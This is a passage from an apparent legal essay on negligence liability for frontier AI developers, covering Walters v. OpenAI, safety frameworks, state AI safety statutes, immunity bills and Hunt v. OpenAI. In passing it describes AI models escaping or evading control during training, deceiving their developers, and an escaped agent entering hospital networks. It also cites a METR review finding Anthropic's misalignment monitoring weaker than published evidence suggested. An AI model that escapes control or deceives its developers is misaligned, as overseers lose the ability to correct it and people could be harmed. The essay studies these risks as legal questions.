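Companies can also use industry practice, as OpenAI did successfully in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. The summary falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon found that this was wrong and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which in Georgia requires at least negligence by the publisher.

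Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several independent reasons. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Walters had suffered no actual loss. Walters also failed to show negligence. OpenAI presented evidence that it led the industry in trying to reduce false output and that it warned users about errors. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a system known to make mistakes at all, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability.

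The ruling came from a trial court and binds no other court. Its treatment of industry practice also depends on defamation law, because Georgia measures a publisher's care by the skill normally exercised in its profession. For physical injuries, courts usually follow the rule from *The T. J. Hooper* that a whole industry can be careless, so being the most careful company in a careless industry would be a weaker defence in those cases.

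The reasoning about warnings is even harder to apply to other kinds of harm, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital's computers. The journalist saw the warnings and could check the lawsuit, but the hospital's patients would never have seen a warning and could have done nothing about the attack.

But Cason's point about proof applies to every kind of negligence claim. The claimant must identify something that a careful developer would have done, in addition to showing that the company knew its system was dangerous and released it. Rivals' safety frameworks make this easier. A claimant suing xAI, for example, could point out that OpenAI and Meta both wrote that they would stop *developing* a sufficiently dangerous model, while xAI's 2025 policy described shutting down a running one. xAI's defence would be that custom means what companies do, not what they write in their frameworks.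 The recent pauses matter because there was little practice to cite before 2026.

### Ordinary workers or professionals?

The weight a court gives to custom also depends on whether it treats AI developers as ordinary employees or as professionals. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes both possibilities. If developers are ordinary employees, a jury asks what a reasonably prudent developer would have done, and the employer is liable for its staff's negligence. If they are professionals, like doctors and lawyers, the court asks whether they departed from the established customs of their field. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school meets the standard, even if most colleagues strongly disagree with it.

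Choi thinks the professional standard is arguably the better fit, because AI practices change quickly and experts disagree about which are reasonable. It would also require AI experts to testify about their customs, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. The main drawback is that a handful of companies could influence their own legal standard. Anthropic's February rewrite would then affect claims against its rivals, since a claimant could no longer cite Anthropic's old promise as the field's current custom.

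Professional status would have some drawbacks for developers. Choi notes that the economic loss rule does not apply to professional malpractice, so a developer might have to pay for purely financial harm that the rule would otherwise exclude. Developers might also need malpractice insurance of a kind that did not exist when Choi wrote. Some commentators think professional status requires licensing, although Choi doubts this.

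The professional standard seems reasonable for technical disputes, such as which test best detects a model's ability to help make a weapon. It is much less suitable for the decision to halt. Executives usually make that decision under commercial pressure, and a jury doesn't need expertise in machine learning to judge whether they ignored a bad test result.

### Does a promise to pause create a duty?

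A claimant may argue that a safety policy creates a duty of its own. Two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the summary of US law that Mukherjee and Chang cite, cover this kind of duty. Under section 323, someone who undertakes to provide a service that another person needs for protection must use reasonable care, and is liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk or if the other person is harmed because of relying on them. Section 324A extends this duty to third parties, such as workers hurt because their employer's outside safety inspector was careless. It also applies where the inspector has taken over a duty that the employer owed the workers.

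In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out, a tug ran aground, and sea water damaged the cargo on its barge. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to provide a light, but once it had led sailors to rely on one, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

A promise to pause fits this doctrine badly because a safety policy addresses everyone, rather than a particular group such as the sailors who steer by a lighthouse. Section 323 also leaves open whether a promise is enough if the person never starts to perform it. Developers could not rely much on that point, because they do test their models and publish results.

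The risk condition is harder for a claimant to meet. Courts commonly compare the danger with what it would have been without the defendant's promise. Training a dangerous model increases risk, but breaking a promise to stop training it does not make the model more dangerous than if the developer had never made the promise.

That leaves reliance, which the plaintiff in *Hunt v. OpenAI* pleads. The strongest case would involve a business that gave up its own protection because of the developer's promise. Suppose a hospital group decides against buying an extra security system because a developer has assured it in writing that it will not release any model with Critical hacking ability. The developer releases one anyway, an attacker uses it to disable the hospital's equipment, and a patient dies. The patient's family would have a plausible claim under section 324A, but a member of the public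 who had merely read the policy and felt reassured would not.

In its safety policy, Anthropic calls its safety goals "not hard commitments" and says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so it would be unreasonable to rely on either as a guarantee. It makes a more definite promise about its Risk Reports, which describe its models' dangers and safeguards every three to six months. It says it will either follow the practices described there or track and report noteworthy changes. If it dropped an important safeguard without ever reporting the change, it would break that promise regardless of the competitive situation.

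A company can usually withdraw an undertaking, provided it does not leave people worse off than if it had never made one. The Coast Guard could have closed its lighthouse after warning sailors. By publishing its new policy in February 2026, Anthropic probably ended any duty its old promise had created towards people who could still protect themselves. It would still be liable for harm from earlier carelessness. Notice could also come too late, because Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect and a customer might need months to install its own safeguards.

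Withdrawal would not affect a developer's ordinary duty of care for risks it creates. Claimants need the undertaking doctrine mainly when the company can argue that it merely failed to help, for instance by not controlling a user.

### Warnings as evidence of knowledge

Public warnings are more useful to claimants than promises, because they help to show that a harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues made this point in 2024 about the misuse of AI, noting that many frontier companies acknowledge that it could happen. Courts can generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, and a rival that published no warnings would struggle to argue that nobody in the industry knew of the risk.

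The warnings have since become more specific. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks including biological weapons and loss of control, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had written that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

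In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Here a developer takes a position close to Kierans and colleagues' view that a careful developer plans in writing. But OpenAI called the most rigorous form of this documentation an aspiration, so a court should not read the statement as describing current industry practice.

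On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to public release, with limits on employees' use, but Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes a delay to training. The difference would matter in court because a model can escape or misbehave during training without being released. Both report that Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

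Amodei said the decision was proactive and no incident had triggered it. He also said Anthropic had paused the release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. This statement is evidence of care because Anthropic waited. Had it released the models anyway, the statement would have been very damaging, since it identifies both the shortcoming and the precaution.

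In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general halt to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first and because its benefits are great. He believes safe AI is possible and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who proposed shared safety limits at about the same time, argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

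These explanations bear on the burden side of Hand's formula, where the evidence on cost is mixed. OpenAI reports that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", while Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced its delay. One morning's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but the rise would make it harder for Anthropic to tell a jury that investors would never tolerate a pause.

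The warnings alone cannot prove breach, as *Walters* illustrates. Amodei seems content with a negligence standard. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies should be responsible for harms "when they fail to exercise reasonable care".

### Was the disclosure itself careful?

A company can also describe a risk carelessly. Under section 311 of the same Restatement, someone who negligently gives false information can be liable for physical harm that results when another person reasonably acts on it. Someone can be negligent by failing to check the facts or by describing them badly.

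Outside reviewers can help a court judge whether a developer took reasonable care, because they may see material that the public cannot. Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers of its Risk Reports to assess the reasoning and to say whether any redactions are relevant to their disagreements with the company. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published such a review in October 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples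 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A claimant could make good use of that criticism. Even if a conclusion is correct, the published evidence for it can make the safeguards look better than they are, and a customer might rely on that evidence when deciding how closely to supervise a model. Anthropic could reply that it had good reasons to withhold the examples, such as security, and that it let METR see them and publish its criticism, both of which suggest some care.

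Such a review would matter more after a later accident. If a more capable model caused harm that better monitoring would have caught, Anthropic could not claim it was unaware of the weakness. It would have to show how it had responded to the criticism.

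## Laws that require published safety plans, and bills that would grant immunity for them

Companies first published safety frameworks voluntarily. Some states now require them, so claimants can now argue that a developer was negligent because it broke the law. The first bill of this kind, California's SB 1047, would have gone further than any statute that followed.

### California's vetoed bill

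The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. It referred to a developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a model acting with little supervision.

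Before training began, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have needed a written protocol describing in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The developer would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and make it specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

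SB 1047 would therefore have required developers to have the halt plan that Kierans and colleagues later argued ordinary negligence law already requires. It would also have required them to publish the plan and to consider NIST's guidance, which had included the halt action for about a month when the bill passed.

The state's Attorney General could have sued for damages, an injunction or a penalty. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. Injured people would have gained no new right to sue, but they would have kept their existing rights.

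SB 1047 also listed factors for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had been careful, including the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could not have escaped liability just by matching its rivals.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Developers still owed the ordinary duty of care, but claimants had no statute from the bill to cite for what reasonable care includes, in particular planning for a shutdown.

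### Three statutes from one template

Newsom then convened a working group, whose report led to a new bill, SB 53. A California Assembly analysis calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. SB 53 became the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

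Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template.

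The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they place most of the burden on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

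| Law | Main duties begin | Halt plan | Deadline to report incidents | Maximum penalty | Private suits under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Required and published | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | None created |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Not expressly required | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Only the Attorney General can seek penalties |
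| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not expressly required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No private right of action |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, or 2028 for frameworks and audits | Not expressly required | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No private right of action |

A large developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its cybersecurity and its response to incidents. New York requires the developer to describe these topics "in detail", while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

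None of the ten topics is about halting training. The closest is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could describe that review fully without saying when it would stop training.

Developers must also describe how they approach incorporating national standards, which gives some support to Kierans and colleagues' position. NIST's guidance probably counts as a national standard, so a company that leaves out the halt action may come under pressure to explain why.

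A large developer must also comply with its framework, whatever it contains. If the framework has a halt clause, the company is legally required to follow that clause until it changes the framework, which it can do by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company might try to avoid being bound by its firmest promises by putting them in a separate voluntary policy. But the statutes define a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that this definition covers the voluntary policy too.

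All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They exempt statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest company can still break this rule through carelessness. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full text for five years, which gives a claimant's lawyer a specific document to request in discovery.

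The duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers must report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Van der Merwe and colleagues' escaped worm might not count unless it did more than $1 billion of damage or had deceived its developer in this way. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

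These reports go to state officials and are exempt from public records laws, so someone harmed by a model may not know that the developer reported a similar incident months earlier.

The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company deciding whether to halt an expensive training run would probably worry more about a suit for damages.

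### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

Suppose the motorist from the first section hit the cyclist while driving 50 miles an hour where the limit was 30. The cyclist would not have to persuade a jury that 50 was too fast, because the legislature has already decided that. This doctrine is called negligence per se, and Choi gives traffic laws as an example of the well-defined situations that it suits. The cyclist must still prove that the speeding caused the injury.

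The effect of a statutory violation on a negligence claim varies by state. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a violation raises a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. Illinois courts generally treat a violation as evidence of negligence and leave the jury to weigh it.

The claimant must belong to the class of people that the statute protects. Speed limits, for example, protect other road users. The class is less clear for SB 53, because the legislature's findings mention public trust and the need to alert policymakers as well as public safety. Someone hurt in an AI catastrophe can plausibly argue that the legislature meant to protect people like them. The developer will answer that a law meant to inform everyone does not protect any particular class.

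The injury must also be of the type that the statute aims to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner failed to provide the pens that the law required for animals, and the sea washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claim failed because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading. The AI statutes concern catastrophes, so they probably don't cover the death of a single chatbot user. Families in such cases have relied on criminal statutes on suicide instead. The question is harder if a model evades control and injures ten people when it could easily have killed a thousand. The claimants could reasonably argue that the risk was still catastrophic.

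A court will then look at the statute's provisions on private suits. New York and Illinois both state that their laws create no private right of action "associated with violations", so an injured person cannot sue simply because a developer broke the law. But a claimant alleging negligence per se sues under ordinary negligence law and borrows only the standard of conduct from the statute. All three statutes also preserve rights and remedies under existing law.

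Developers will argue that borrowing the standard lets private claimants enforce the statute indirectly, and that "associated with" is broad enough to prevent this. Courts have disagreed about similar provisions. California's text is better for claimants because it reserves only suits for the civil penalty to the Attorney General and does not mention suits for damages.

The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. This suggests that New York's legislature expected disputes about who caused the harm, which are more typical of suits for damages than of suits over missing documents.

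A developer that follows sound safety protocols privately but publishes no framework breaks only the duty to publish. If its model then causes a catastrophe, publication probably would not have prevented the harm. A court might treat the violation like driving with an expired licence, which is illegal but does not show that the person drove badly.

A developer with no protocols is in a worse position, because the statutes also require it to write and implement them. The claimant would still have to show that a lawful framework would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when the company chooses most of the framework's contents and need not include a halt plan.

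Now suppose that the developer publishes a framework promising to stop training any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability. A model passes, managers keep training it, and it disables computers at dozens of hospitals, killing patients. The violation is closely connected to the deaths, because following the framework would have stopped the training. In the Wal-Mart case, the Indiana Supreme Court refused to treat a company's manual as the legal standard of care. But no legislature had ordered Wal-Mart to follow its manual, whereas these three legislatures have ordered large AI developers to comply with their own frameworks.

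The developer could reasonably reply that courts defer to a speed limit because the legislature chose the number, but no legislature chose the hacking test. If breaking any framework were negligence per se, a company with strict rules could be liable for conduct that would be legal at a rival with lax ones. A court that accepts this argument could still let the jury consider the broken rule as ordinary evidence. The claimant probably has a fair chance of obtaining a presumption of negligence in California and a worse chance in New York or Illinois. In all three states, a jury would probably take the broken promise seriously.

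### Why obeying the law is not a complete defence

Choi writes that compliance with AI safety standards could be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof. Similarly, a driver who stays under the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent, because the limit sets only a minimum standard of care and cannot account for every danger. The three statutes support this view. Each provides that its duties add to those under other law and do not relieve anyone of those other duties.

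California's legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This wording would make it hard for a developer to argue that publishing the required documents satisfies its duty of care.

How much compliance helps a defendant depends on what the law required. If a regulator had examined a particular safeguard and approved it, a jury would want a good reason to find that the company should have used a better one. Compliance with SB 53 shows that a company described its approach and followed it, but the approach could be poor.

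The Illinois audits will have the same limitation. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but not on whether its thresholds are strict enough. A clean report would still impress a jury. An unfavourable one would be very useful to a claimant, because it would list failures found by an expert with no financial interest in the company, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

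The statutes may affect even the companies they exempt. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework. But in SB 53's findings, the legislature describes creating, using and publishing one as an "industry best practice" among major developers. A claimant could offer that finding as evidence of what careful companies do. The developer could cite another finding, about the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

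### Immunity in exchange for publication

Developers that must publish their safety plans and can still face negligence suits have a reason to want immunity in return for publishing. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill in Illinois that would grant it, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

Under this bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. To qualify for this protection, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

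Under the bill, the protocol need contain only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and safeguards, and an illustration of what the developer "may" do when a model reaches a threshold. The bill does not require a halt plan. To gain immunity, a developer must follow its protocol before release, but the bill does not clearly require it to keep doing so afterwards. A developer that stopped monitoring its model a month after release might therefore keep its immunity, unless its conduct was reckless.

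If a jury valued each death at $5 million, a careless developer would owe $495 million for 99 deaths but, because of the threshold, nothing for 100.

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. OpenAI said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another bill, SB 3261, which would require a public plan for safety and child protection and make developers liable for certain injuries to children.

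Two law professors also criticised SB 3444. Anat Lior said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Recklessness may be easier to prove than intent, because developers warn openly about the dangers, but the bill would still protect a developer that was careless but not reckless.

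Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires publication without offering immunity. Any bill the current General Assembly has not passed lapses when its term ends in January 2027.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower federal bill, the RISE Act (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025). It would protect developers when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use AI in their work for clients. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer must first publish a model card and a model specification, which describe the system. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

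Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* adds that developers would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant way the system fails. The bill would not protect reckless or fraudulent developers. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity", since professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

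As of April 2026, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 had no cosponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' record of the bill. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Is the trade worth making?

The best argument for immunity is that nobody knows exactly what reasonable care requires of an AI developer. A jury deciding after a disaster may think the missing precaution was obvious, even if experts disagreed about it beforehand. With a published checklist, companies would know in advance what they must do. The checklist could also make them disclose information they would otherwise keep private. Publication can make rivals safer too, and immunity would be one way to reward the company for that benefit.

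But a state can get the same information by requiring it. Large developers must already publish frameworks in California and will soon have to in New York and Illinois. Illinois would therefore give up its residents' negligence claims in return for documents that these companies must publish anyway.

Supporters of limited liability also argue that developers cannot control what people do with a general-purpose tool. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who opposed SB 1047 and compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The article replies that a consumer chatbot results from thousands of design decisions, and that most people use it through an app the developer controls. Ng's comparison is stronger when a customer has downloaded a model and retrained it, but it doesn't apply when a model escapes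 during training, because no customer is involved.

The Argument reports a poll in which 79% of respondents thought companies should definitely or probably be liable when their chatbots' advice leads to harm. That shows little public support for immunity, though the poll asked about advice, so it is weaker evidence of views on liability for catastrophes. According to the article, liability can also go too far. If companies were liable for all medical advice, chatbots might stop telling people to go to the emergency room when they need to.

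Immunity would also weaken a company's reason to take precautions. In the earlier invented example, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would save money by adopting a halt plan. With immunity, it would weigh only the harm to itself against the cost of the plan, and that harm could easily be less.

The RISE Act is easier to defend than SB 3444, because a patient who receives bad advice could still sue the doctor, who has some ability to check the AI's output. The protection would be less reasonable where the doctor could not realistically have spotted the error. Under SB 3444, the victims of a catastrophe might be able to sue only a terrorist with no money. A legislature that wants to reward publication could instead have courts presume that a company with a good published plan took reasonable care, unless the claimant proves otherwise.

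### Where federal preemption stands

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, although Illinois can do so only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides the three state statutes. When Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of the three main federal proposals, which include the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a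 task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

If Congress replaced only the state rules on frameworks and reporting, someone injured by an AI system would lose the negligence per se argument but could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. A federal immunity like the one in the RISE Act would bar the ordinary claim too, in the cases it covered.

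## Hunt v. OpenAI: suing before any harm has happened

Someone who expects an AI catastrophe has reason to sue before it happens. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer and AI safety campaigner, asked a federal court for an injunction to keep OpenAI's products out of the state. In *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, Hunt explained that the ban would last until OpenAI could demonstrate safety measures that it had "itself called for".

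### The complaint

Hunt represented himself. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii recounts in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), he brought five claims, all under state law:

- public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares;
- breach of the public trust, a doctrine in Hawaii's constitution that protects natural resources;
- product liability for a defective design;
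- product liability for failure to warn;
- negligent design.

Hunt alleged that OpenAI had admitted the extreme risks of its products and then sped up their development while cutting back safety and transparency. His main example was a decision in April 2025 to remove significant guardrails against misinformation, which he called a dramatic departure from the company's earlier public commitments. He may have meant the new Preparedness Framework OpenAI published that month, under which the company stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

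The failure-to-warn claim is somewhat at odds with the rest of the complaint, in which Hunt described OpenAI's leaders warning about advanced AI. But a customer can learn very little about which uses of a product are dangerous from an executive's remark about the fate of humanity.

### Why the court dismissed it

On 17 September 2025 the court granted OpenAI's motion to dismiss because Hunt lacked standing. To have standing, he needed a concrete injury that was actual or imminent, affected him personally, resulted from OpenAI's conduct and was something the court could remedy.

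The court found the harms too speculative. It italicized the hedges in Hunt's complaint, which said that professional jobs "could" face disruption, AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and tourism faced "potential" disruption. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a future injury must be "certainly impending". The Supreme Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, a somewhat easier test, but Hunt's allegations would probably have failed that too.

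The harms were also not personal to Hunt. He argued that his expertise and years of advocacy set him apart from other residents, and cited Hawaii Supreme Court cases in support. The court replied that federal standing rules are stricter and that expertise does not give anyone a personal stake. It quoted a California federal judge who had told the plaintiffs in *Cousart v. OpenAI* that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting" and dismissed their similar complaint in 2024.

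The injunction would also have achieved little, because OpenAI's competitors could have kept selling comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's inaction on greenhouse gases even though new rules would solve only part of the problem. But Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, and no statute gave Hunt a similar right.

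The court let Hunt amend four of the five claims because he could conceivably plead a real injury. It permanently dismissed the public trust claim because that doctrine binds the state and its agencies, and OpenAI is a private company. It declined to decide whether the case raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the other branches.

The court did not find that OpenAI had been careful. It did not decide whether OpenAI owed or breached a duty of care, and it did not consider whether OpenAI's safety promises were an undertaking that created a separate duty.

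Hunt filed a second amended complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI. On 9 October the judge told the company to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported that OpenAI had repeated its objections that the injury was speculative and the remedy would be useless. Neither report covers the outcome.

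### Two separate obstacles

The US Constitution requires standing for any claim in federal court, while negligence law requires damage in whichever court hears the case. OpenAI challenged Hunt's standing and, according to the summary of its motion in MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), also argued that the design and warning claims failed because Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury. The judge did not need to rule on the second argument.

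A claimant can have standing to sue and still lose a negligence claim because no damage has occurred. In *Krottner v. Starbucks* (2010), a thief had taken a laptop containing the unencrypted Social Security numbers of about 97,000 employees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court whose rulings bind federal judges in Hawaii, held that employees had standing because the threat of identity theft was credible and immediate. In a separate ruling the same day, it upheld the dismissal of their negligence claim because, under Washington state law, the danger of future harm is not damage. So even if Hunt had persuaded the court that a catastrophe was imminent, his negligent design claim could still have failed.

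### Would a state court have been better?

Hunt could have sued in a Hawaii state court. State courts set their own standing rules, and Hawaii's Supreme Court held in 2019 that standing there is a matter of judicial prudence, not a limit on a court's power to hear a case. OpenAI could probably have moved such a case to federal court, because it and Hunt are from different states. But if the federal court then found that Hunt lacked standing, it would normally have had to send the case back to state court.

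MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) quotes Hunt as writing that Hawaii's courts had already established "the exact legal framework needed", partly through the 2024 *Nāwahine* settlement. In that case, young people had sued the state's transport department over greenhouse gas emissions. The settlement is weak support for a claim against a private company, because the defendant was a public body and a settlement is not a precedent. A state court would have been more likely to consider Hunt's claim, but it would still have asked what damage he had suffered.

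Someone whom an AI system has already harmed would have standing to seek damages, but would find it harder to get an injunction. Los Angeles police choked Adolph Lyons unconscious during a traffic stop, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) the Supreme Court held that he could not seek an injunction against chokeholds because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. Similarly, a firm that an AI agent has hacked could sue for the cost of repairs, but to stop the developer's next training run in federal court, it would have to show that it was likely to be harmed again.

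### Medical monitoring

Courts have sometimes let people recover money when they face only a risk of harm, and the best-known example is medical monitoring. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a tyre company's toxic waste had contaminated the wells of four people who lived beside a landfill. None of them had cancer. The California Supreme Court held that they could recover the cost of regular check-ups if medical experts showed that the exposure made the check-ups reasonably necessary. Courts applying *Potter* consider how large the exposure was, how toxic the chemicals are, how much the risk of disease has risen, how serious the disease is, and whether early detection would help.

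Other courts have rejected claims for medical monitoring by people without symptoms. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railway worker with no symptoms had breathed asbestos dust for about an hour each working day for three years. His experts estimated his added risk of cancer at 1% to 5% and the cost of check-ups at $950 a year. The US Supreme Court, applying a federal statute on railway injuries, refused to award him a lump sum for monitoring. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim over dioxin in 2005, partly because it thought the legislature should decide whether to allow such claims.

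Hunt could not have used this route even in California. A resident who fears a future AI catastrophe has not yet been exposed to anything, and no check-up would detect the danger early. The route fits better if an AI agent has already escaped and entered, for example, a hospital's network. The hospital may need months of scans to find out whether the agent left anything behind, much as an exposed worker needs X-rays. It would still have to persuade a court to extend a rule about human bodies to computers. If the agent had damaged nothing, the hospital would also have to overcome the economic loss rule.

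### The cost of precautions

A person who spends money to avoid a danger has at least lost something measurable. In *Anderson v. Hannaford Brothers* (2011), hackers had stolen up to 4.2 million card numbers from a supermarket chain, and criminals had already used some of them. A federal appeals court held that under Maine law customers could claim the cost of replacing their cards and buying identity theft insurance, because these were reasonable steps to limit a harm already under way.

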